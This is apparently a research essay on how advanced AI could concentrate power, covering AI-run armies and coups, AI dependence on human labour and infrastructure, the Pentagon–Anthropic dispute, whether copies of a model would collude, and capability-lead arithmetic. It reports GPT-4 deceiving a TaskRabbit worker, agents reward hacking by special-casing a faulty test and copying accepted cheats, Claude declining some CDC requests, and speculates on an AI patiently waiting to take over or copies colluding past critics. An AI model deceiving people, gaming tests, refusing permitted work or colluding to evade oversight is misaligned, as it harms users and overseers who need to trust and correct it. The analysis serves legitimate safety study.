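Their argument rests on the idea that human reluctance to obey has been a crucial check on power, which history supports only in part. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But in May 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, the authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. Refusal works when enough people refuse at once. Still, a commander who knows that some soldiers will refuse has to be careful about what he orders, even if he could replace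 each of them, so using machines instead of soldiers might weaken this check a great deal.

Amodei makes a similar point about today's autocracies, which need people to carry out their orders and are limited by what those people will do. His worry about "fingers on the button" is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies, including his own. He thinks the companies mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to build to create an autocracy would be illegal or look very suspicious.

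### States that no longer need their citizens

Citizens could also lose their influence over the state without a coup. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators. If AI did most of this work and generated most of the revenue, a government could neglect its citizens and suffer little for it. Each step towards this might look sensible, since a ministry that automates its paperwork saves money. Voters could keep their formal rights but no longer be able to defend them through strikes, tax revolts and refusals to cooperate. Amodei agrees that the economy's need for the population is what ultimately protects democracy.

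Oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a test, since their governments can raise money without taxing people much. Michael Ross found that oil wealth has made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, especially since about 1980. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed individual countries over more than a century, found no general tendency for oil to make them more autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people for money. But even the richest oil state still needs human police and soldiers, so no existing country shows what happens when a government needs neither its people's money nor their labour.

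### Whether a ruler could trust the machines

A dictator who replaced his army with robots would face the guardianship dilemma again, with the AI as the guard. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that attempting such a coup makes it much easier for the AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the operation and can no longer easily use people to keep it in check.

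A challenger could not tempt the AI with the payments in the selectorate model unless he could offer something it wanted. But an emperor at least understood what his Praetorians wanted, while a ruler in 2026 would be staking his life on a loyalty that nobody knows how to verify. He would also depend heavily on the people who train and maintain the machines. If only ten engineers could change what the army obeyed, those ten would be in the top row of the table.

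Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards before seizing power, but think some would be hard for one person to remove alone. They also think leaders may never try to seize power if no clear opportunity arises.

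### What an AI would still need from people

An AI acting for itself would depend on people for its physical existence. Its computers need electricity, and supplying it takes fuel and repair crews. Advanced chips come from a few factories, most of them run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. These factories use machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Records from a large training run show how much repair the computers need. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. About 220 of these involved a faulty chip or its memory. If each of those had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year, and without repairs half would be gone in seven or eight years. Some chips probably worked again after a restart, so the true rate may be lower. An AI that lost its technicians would therefore weaken slowly,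 but losing the electricity grid would stop it within hours or days, once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

Robots cannot yet do most of this work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, mostly arms that repeat a few movements, while the world's labour force numbers several billion. Davidson and colleagues quote Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. But they add that robots need significant progress before they can match people at every task.

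An AI also lacks legal standing. It cannot own a company or sign a lease, and a bank will want to know who controls an account. Grace stresses that people can withhold such rights, and an AI without them would need a human or company to act for it.

But people are often willing to do that for money. In 2023 OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Researchers handled part of the exchange for the model. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, where it could ask people to restock the shelves for an hourly fee, but the shop lost money. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people to do errands that require a body. A *Wired* reporter who signed up found that the jobs on offer were largely publicity for AI start-ups.

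These are small cases, and the agents' owners knew about them. They show that people will take instructions from a machine, but none of the agents paid for anything as difficult or long-lasting as running a power station against the authorities' wishes. An AI might not need to pay people much if it could win them over, as persuasion experiments suggest it sometimes could, or if they had their own reasons to help, as the Tlaxcalans did when they joined Cortés.

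Human labour provides more protection when workers know what they are working for. A crew at a power station supplies electricity to a whole region and doesn't know what each computer does with it. To cut off a dangerous AI, somebody has to identify the right datacentre, and the people responsible have to agree to shut it down, perhaps along with services that hospitals and banks rely on. Hume's point about force applies here too, since people have far more force than any AI does in 2026 but have to agree to use it.

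An AI's dependence on people may also shrink without any effort by the AI. Companies want robots that can repair machinery to save money. A patient AI might do better to wait for people to build these robots than to attempt a takeover while it still needs human repair crews.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When software takes over military work, its supplier gains the power to refuse, as a dispute that began in 2025 shows. American defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

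*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a military supply-chain risk, or might use an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

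The government's case is partly about democracy, since voters choose the president who commands the armed forces but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Officials also feared that a supplier with objections might fail them during an operation. They said Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company for permission to make an exception to its limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The executive's questions made officials worry that Anthropic might disable its software.

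Anthropic replied that the military makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written for, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company had no technical way to enforce its terms, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude, or change or switch off a model the military had already installed.

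The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the department had kept negotiating after calling the company a threat, and had written "we are very close here" the day after the formal decision. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they were irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using an old one for ever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the majority judges had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

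Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage, and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

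A supplier's refusal differs from a soldier's, whichever side is right about the law. A soldier knows what he has been ordered to do and can refuse at that moment. Anthropic could refuse only in advance, for whole categories of use, and could not see whether the military kept to the terms. But a supplier's decision covers every copy of its model, while a soldier can refuse only for himself. This makes the supplier's objection more powerful and gives some weight to the government's complaint about unelected executives. If a company could stop an army by changing a model, it could also direct that army, which is close to the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear.

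Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped the agency find a suitable arrangement. A model that refused illegal orders would behave more like a conscientious soldier, because it would receive each order as it was given. But it would be easier to deceive than most soldiers, because it may have only the information its operators give it. The developer or the government could also train the next version to obey.

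At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. General Xu was in a similar position in 1989, when he was imprisoned for refusing and other commanders took their troops into Beijing.

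## Whether copies of an AI would act together

How much power many copies of one model could gain depends on whether they would act together. If they ran an army, for example, they might all obey an order or all refuse it. Hobbes thought that ants cooperate without a ruler, while people need a common power to hold them to their agreements. Copies of a model could be like either. Their shared weights make them more alike than any two ants, but they have separate tasks and histories.

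### Why human groups lose effort as they grow

Coordination cost is the time, errors and conflicts that arise when many people or agents work on one project. It tends to grow faster than the group does, because the number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster. In a group of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives:

n(n − 1) / 2

Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand people form 499,500. If every pair spent one minute a week keeping each other informed, each person would spend nine minutes a week on this in the smaller group and almost 17 hours in the larger one. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, used this reasoning in 1975 to explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later.

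Organisations use managers to avoid most of these conversations. With one manager for every ten people at each level, a thousand workers need 111 managers and only 1,110 reporting lines. But a message between workers in different divisions may pass through five managers, and any of them can delay it or get it wrong.

People also work less hard in groups. The French engineer Max Ringelmann found that men pulling a rope in a team of eight each pulled only about half as hard as they did alone. Some of that loss came from poor timing. But in a 1974 experiment, blindfolded volunteers pulled less hard when they merely believed that others were pulling behind them. A worker can have a good reason to shirk. Suppose she would need at least $20 to make some extra work worth the effort, and the work would earn $100. She would do it if she kept the money, but not if she had to share it equally with nine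 colleagues, because her share would be only $10.

Even people who work hard may want different things. Pizarro and Almagro conquered Peru together and then fought over who should have Cuzco.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against the World Team, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four young players suggested moves, team members argued about them on a public forum, and the team played the move with the most votes. The game lasted four months, and Kasparov won in 62 moves.

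The World Team played far better than most of its members could have alone. One of its advisers, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a record of everyone's analysis and added ideas from much stronger players. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including a new idea on move 10 that gave Kasparov serious trouble. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

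Relying on one person also hurt the World's play. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after move 50. On move 54 the other three advisers suggested moves that would have held the draw, but the voters followed Krush, whose move lost. Four moves later her recommendation arrived late because of an email mix-up, and the voters chose a weaker move, but the game was already lost.

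Kasparov's game against the World Team shows that thousands of weaker players do not add up to one player stronger than the champion, but not that one brilliant mind can generally beat thousands of people. A chess team can make only one move at a time, whereas 50,000 people in a real conflict could do 50,000 different things. Kasparov also consulted two other strong players and read the World Team's forum during the game. If people ever had to resist an AI, they would probably resemble the World Team, arguing and voting in public, but it is less clear that thousands of copies of the AI would resemble Kasparov.

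### The case that copies would form a superorganism

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that copies of one mind could escape most of the problems of human groups. He was writing about emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

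Shulman argued that an owner could save a worker's state when it was rested and fully briefed, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply output several times. A worker that cared about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. In a competitive market, groups with such members could outbid others for computing power and eventually make up most of the population.

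Deletion would also keep the copies loyal. The owner could test one saved state exhaustively, and every copy made from it would start with the same motives. Deleting and replacing each copy after a short time would leave it little chance to develop different ones. A government could staff its whole army, police and civil service with such copies. Shulman also imagined a war in which one side could destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own members in the retaliation. Selfish individuals would find that prospect terrible, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and make new copies.

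Biologists explain self-sacrifice among relatives with a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives tends to spread if:

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the animal loses by helping, and B is the number its relative gains. The relatedness r is roughly the fraction of genes the two share through recent ancestors. It is ½ for full siblings, so a gene for dying to save siblings can spread if it saves three of them (½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1) but not if it saves only one. Among ants, bees and wasps, full sisters have a relatedness of ¾ because their father has only one set of chromosomes to pass on. This may help explain why workers raise their sisters instead of having young, though termites also have sterile workers, and termite fathers have two sets of chromosomes.

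For exact copies, relatedness (r) is 1, so Hamilton's rule (rB > C) becomes B > C. If the rule applied to AI, a copy would make any sacrifice whose benefit to the other copies (B) exceeded the copy's own loss (C).

But the rule predicts which genes natural selection will spread, and sharing genes does not by itself make anyone unselfish. Identical twins also have a relatedness of 1, yet they have separate ambitions and sometimes quarrel, probably because twins were too rare for evolution to adapt people to having one. The cells of a body also share nearly all their genes, and some do die for the benefit of the rest, but this behavior evolved over hundreds of millions of years of selection among whole bodies. For today's models, training takes the place of this selection, so how copies treat each other depends heavily on what the developer rewards. Rewarding each copy for its own results could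 produce quite different behavior from rewarding it for the team's results.

Shulman gave another reason to expect unselfish copies. Suppose an emulation cares about its own future copies but not about copies that others make. If it is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, it will want each to care about the other, and might alter them to make sure they do.

Copies of a model already avoid some of the difficulties of human groups, since a new copy needs no training. An operator can also start a hundred copies from the same saved context, so they all remember the work done up to that point. After that they have to communicate, and the amount of communication can grow with the number of pairs, as in human groups. If each of 1,000 copies wrote an update of 500 tokens and read everyone else's, the group would read about 500 million tokens in every round.

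The ten thousand agents that worked on OpenAI's fluid problem form about 50 million pairs, but they sent fewer than one message for every 18 pairs. OpenAI used Codex to pass ideas between groups of agents, much as a company uses managers.

### Why copies with the same weights can have different aims

Copies of an AI share a goal if each is trying to bring about the same outcome in the world, such as the passage of a certain law. If each copy's goal is instead to complete its own task, the copies will compete whenever their tasks conflict or they need the same chips. For example, a landlord and a tenant might each ask a copy of the same model to negotiate the rent. If both copies do their jobs properly, one will push for a higher rent and the other for a lower one, even though their weights are identical.

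The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, pointing out that organisms, families and firms share values far more than nations do. This suggests that keeping values the same gets harder as groups grow. Even members who share values perfectly can coordinate poorly, because they still need to know what the others are doing. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also become hard to merge again. An owner who keeps restarting them from one saved state avoids this, but loses much of what they learned at work. Hanson thought that contracts, trade and property rights would bring most of the same benefits more cheaply. He accepted that workers trained for the same kind of job might all be copies of one mind and so coordinate a little better, but saw no reason to expect this across a whole civilisation.

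Current practice combines what the two describe. Most copies start fresh from the same weights and stop when their task is done, much as Shulman proposed. But agents that work for weeks keep notes about their project, and two copies with very different notes may behave differently.

Copies might also cooperate without having the same aims. Suppose two copies can each choose whether to help the other. If both help, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one helps, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. Each copy gains more by refusing to help, whatever the other does, so two selfish strangers would probably both refuse and gain 1 each. But two copies with the same weights and the same information will usually make the same choice, which leaves only two likely outcomes, 3 each or 1 each. A copy that realised this would have a reason to help. The cognitive scientist Douglas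 Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Philosophers disagree about whether it is valid, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. It is also weaker when the copies have different information, as the landlord's and the tenant's copies do.

Being alike is a disadvantage when the copies share a flaw. Suppose five reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss a given error only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). If they are copies with the same blind spot, all five will miss it one time in ten, so adding reviewers doesn't help. If an AI relied on millions of copies of itself, they could all make the same mistake at the same time.

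### When a team of agents beats a single agent

Early experiments with teams of agents went badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent systems and found that they often did little better than a single agent. The researchers collected more than 1,600 records of these systems at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some teams were badly designed. In others, agents misunderstood one another, worked at cross purposes or failed to check the result properly. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that better models will not solve all of these problems, because even a group of sophisticated individuals can fail badly if its organisation is flawed.

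Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then tested when teams help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. In the other three, they debated as equals, followed a coordinator, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member could do less thinking. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team did on each set of tasks, averaged over the models.

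| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team, relative to one agent | Worst kind of team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Teams did well in financial analysis because one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, laying out the stone and crafting it. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check the supplies and a third make the wall. Two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and the messages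 about them used computing power that the team needed for reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results when one agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Agents that worked separately repeated one another's errors, as one would expect of copies with the same blind spots.

These results apply to 2025 models in teams of no more than four, and the fixed budget put the teams at a disadvantage. An owner with spare chips could let every member of a team think for as long as a single agent would. But later work suggests that the problem persists. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. It also cites debate experiments in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority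 views.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of AI agents of different sizes on building web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell until the team had about eight members, then began to rise. This doesn't show how good the applications were, but it suggests that coordination can require a lot of computation long before a team has thousands of members.

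OpenAI's 10,000 agents nevertheless solved their fluid problem. Mathematics suits large groups because agents can try many approaches at once, only one has to work, and others can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Seizing power would probably include some work like this, but it would also include long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before. The small teams did worst on such sequences, and having more copies would help much less with them.

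### How cheating spread from agent to agent

Agents in a group can also influence one another's conduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in, and about 80% of them ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

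Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as described. An agent that cheated typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it required.

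Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others could open a file that listed their teammates' earlier work and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

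Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% by the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those without one cheated 2% of the time.

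Some models never copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another 2026 study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

Agents can pick up a habit from one another without pursuing a common plan, as drivers do with speeding. An agent that copied the cheat passed its own test, and it would have passed whether or not any other agent cheated. To carry out a common plan, the agents would have to take on different parts, and some would have to do things that were useless unless others did their parts. Vaid's experiments did not test whether agents would do this.

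The habit did not last very well either. When a second problem came up in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above that 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

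The experiments show that copies with identical weights can behave differently. The same model, under the same rule, cheated almost never or almost always depending on what was in a shared file. Developers who test one copy at a time could therefore miss how a group will behave. The same sensitivity could make it easy to unite a group of copies behind a common purpose, or to dissuade them with a warning. Agents in a group also do not always protect one another. Vaid cites a study of AI research teams in which some agents reported a cheat to the others but could not stop it.

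### Whether many AI systems would collude

Copies of one model might work together against people, and one way to reduce that risk is to use systems that are less alike. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that designers can control the conditions that determine whether very capable AI systems would join forces against humanity, as many writers assume they would. The table lists these conditions and compares them with an ordinary team of copies.

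| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | A team of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Often many |
| Effect of one that refuses | The rest can carry on | The whole scheme fails | Depends on the scheme |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Same weights, histories that partly differ |
| Communication | Free | Only through narrow channels | Usually free |
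| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe | Usually repeated and visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Largely shared |

Drexler proposes dividing large projects among AI systems with different jobs. Some would compete to suggest plans and others to find fault with them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and further systems would check their work. A system could get a harmful plan past its critics only if all of them stayed silent, even though they had different training and their job was to object. He points out that companies have ordinary reasons to work this way, since competing proposals and independent criticism also improve results.

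Critics reply that if twenty systems far cleverer than people could all do better by cooperating, they would find a way to do so that no designer had foreseen. This is a serious worry for systems of that ability, especially when there are only two, such as one that writes and one that checks. But besides sharing an interest in cooperating, each system would have to work out the others' goals and be confident that none would do better by reporting the scheme. Copies could do this more easily than unrelated models, because each could guess how the others would reason by considering how it would reason itself.

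Copies are therefore the hardest case for Drexler's proposal and also the common case, because companies now do most of their AI work with many copies of a few general models. Vaid's results suggest that giving copies different jobs can still help. The reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat ran on the same model as the agents that wrote them. However, the reviewer only had to recognise a crude trick and had nothing to gain by letting it pass.

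Whoever runs the computers decides most of the conditions in Drexler's table. An AI acting for itself would have to persuade copies with different users and tasks to abandon those users and tasks for a common cause, while the copies' owners could still add critics or cut off communication. A company head planning to seize power could give every copy the same goal from the start, restart any that drifted from it, and leave out the critics.

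## Rivals of similar strength

However well the copies of one AI worked together, they would still have to overcome everyone outside the group. People who try to dominate others often fail because some of their opponents are nearly as capable and can join forces.

Exceptionally capable people have never taken over the world partly because someone can be far above average and still have almost no lead over the few people best able to resist them. If ability followed a normal curve across 8 billion people, the most able person would on average be only about 0.15 standard deviations ahead of the second and about 0.4 ahead of the tenth, or roughly 2 and 6 points on an IQ scale.

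### Napoleon and the coalitions

Napoleon Bonaparte, who took power in France in 1799, was probably the best general of his time. He divided his army into corps, each with its own infantry, cavalry and guns. The corps marched quickly on separate roads, and any one of them could hold off a larger enemy for a day until the others arrived.

His opponents made his task easier by not all fighting him at the same time. In 1805 Britain, Austria and Russia formed a coalition, but Prussia waited to see who would win. Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz and then persuaded Prussia not to fight by giving it Hanover, a German territory that belonged to the British king. When Prussia did go to war in 1806, Austria stayed out and the Russian army was still far away. Napoleon crushed the Prussians on 14 October and entered Berlin 13 days later. He beat Russia in 1807 and made it his ally,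 so Austria had no great-power ally on the continent when he beat it again in 1809.

The states Napoleon defeated copied his methods. Austria had adopted the corps system by 1809, and that May it stopped him from crossing the Danube at Aspern, his first major defeat since taking power. Russia reorganised its army along similar lines before 1812. Napoleon had limited Prussia's army to 42,000 soldiers, but Prussia opened its officer ranks to commoners, trained a professional staff and in 1813 called up men of every class.

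Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with roughly half a million men and lost most of them. By August 1813 all four other great powers were fighting him at once, for the first time. They agreed that any army facing Napoleon himself would retreat while the others attacked his marshals. In the next few weeks he won at Dresden, but his subordinates lost four battles elsewhere. In October the allies converged on Leipzig with more than 300,000 men against his 200,000. The Duke of Wellington later said that Napoleon's presence on a battlefield was worth 40,000 men, which would have made up for less than half of the allies' advantage in numbers.

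In March 1814 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised 150,000 men to fight Napoleon and agreed not to make a separate peace. He abdicated in April. When he returned from exile a year later, the powers declared him an outlaw within a week of hearing the news. The British and Prussians defeated him at Waterloo before the main Austrian and Russian armies reached the fighting.

The allies' plan in 1813 worked because Napoleon could be in only one place. An AI general could command every corps at once, so its enemies could not win by avoiding it. But rivals may be able to copy an AI's methods much faster than Napoleon's rivals copied his. Prussia took about seven years to rebuild its army, while AI companies have sometimes matched one another's mathematical results within days.

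### How Qin kept its rivals apart

Rivals do not always unite in time. In the third century BC, seven large states competed for control of China. Qin, the westernmost, had reformed its taxes, conscription and government more thoroughly than the others. In about 266 BC, the minister Fan Ju advised Qin's king to befriend distant states while attacking nearby ones.

Five states combined against Qin in 247 BC and drove its army back. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about 150 years later, Qin then paid people to spread rumours that the coalition's commander wanted his own king's throne, and the king dismissed him. Qin also bribed ministers at rival courts. From 230 BC it conquered the other six states one after another. Qi, the most distant, stayed neutral while the rest fell, and surrendered in 221 BC almost without a fight.

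The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), argues that Qin succeeded where European conquerors failed because it combined deep domestic reforms with ruthless diplomacy. Qin's success is consistent with a 2007 study by William Wohlforth and colleagues, which compared eight cases covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency for international systems to stay balanced.

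An AI or its owner could follow Qin's example by offering each government or company a separate, attractive deal. Opponents might also struggle to see that they needed to unite. Qin's neighbours could see its armies, but a company can keep its best model private, so that only its staff know what the model can do.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the atomic monopoly

Uniting doesn't help rivals if the leader is stronger than all of them combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He found that leaders in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. For example, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later.

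Bostrom thinks the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive advantage while it was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, and von Neumann was among those who wanted it to attack. Instead, in 1946 it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, on terms the Soviet Union rejected.

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation might not use such an advantage:

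- Its leaders may not value ruling the world much more than ruling a rich and safe country, so they have little reason to gamble.
- People often follow moral or legal rules, or settle for a result that is good enough, instead of pursuing as much power as they can get.
- Leaders can't be sure how large their lead is or whether a plan will work.
- They need many other people to agree to the plan and carry it out.
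- Conquest costs money and lives.

Attacking the Soviet Union would have been risky for the United States even while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and around 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect this alone to force a surrender or to keep the Soviet army out of western Europe. The monopoly may therefore never have been decisive, so American restraint is weak evidence of what a country would do with a decisive lead.

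Bostrom thinks these considerations would restrain an AI less. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible would always have a use for more resources, and it might not need to persuade its own copies. Today's models may not be like that, because they learn much of their behaviour from human writing and from developers who try to teach them restraint. A company head who controlled such an AI might still have human scruples, but would need far fewer people to agree.

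### When a lead of a few months matters

Suppose a leader's capability doubles every T months, and a rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader is then more capable by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
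| 2 weeks | 4.5 | about 90 | about 8,200 |

A three-month lead makes the leader 1.7 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. The formula assumes steady progress. If progress is speeding up, the ratio is the factor by which the leader has improved over the past L months.

The leader is more capable than n equal rivals combined when 2^(L/T) is greater than n, where L is its lead and T is the time capability takes to double. Against five rivals, it needs a lead of 2.3 doublings, which is more than nine months if capability doubles every four months but less than five weeks if it doubles every two weeks. This assumes that the rivals' capabilities simply add together. Rivals who quarrel would do worse, as Napoleon's did for years, while rivals who already have armies and factories would do better.

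To use the formula, we need to know how fast capability is doubling. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data. In its revised data, the doubling time for models released since 2023 is a little over four months.

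Progress has probably become faster since then. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic, measured by the company's own version of an Epoch AI index, rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Applying that range to a four-month doubling time shortens it to between six weeks and three months, which makes a three-month lead worth a factor of 2 to 5. This conversion is rough because the index and the time horizon measure different things.

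The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, doublings do not always represent equal progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that models progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

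Tests may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from tests with OpenAI's data on its own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the real one, which also grew much more slowly between June and October. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder even for METR.

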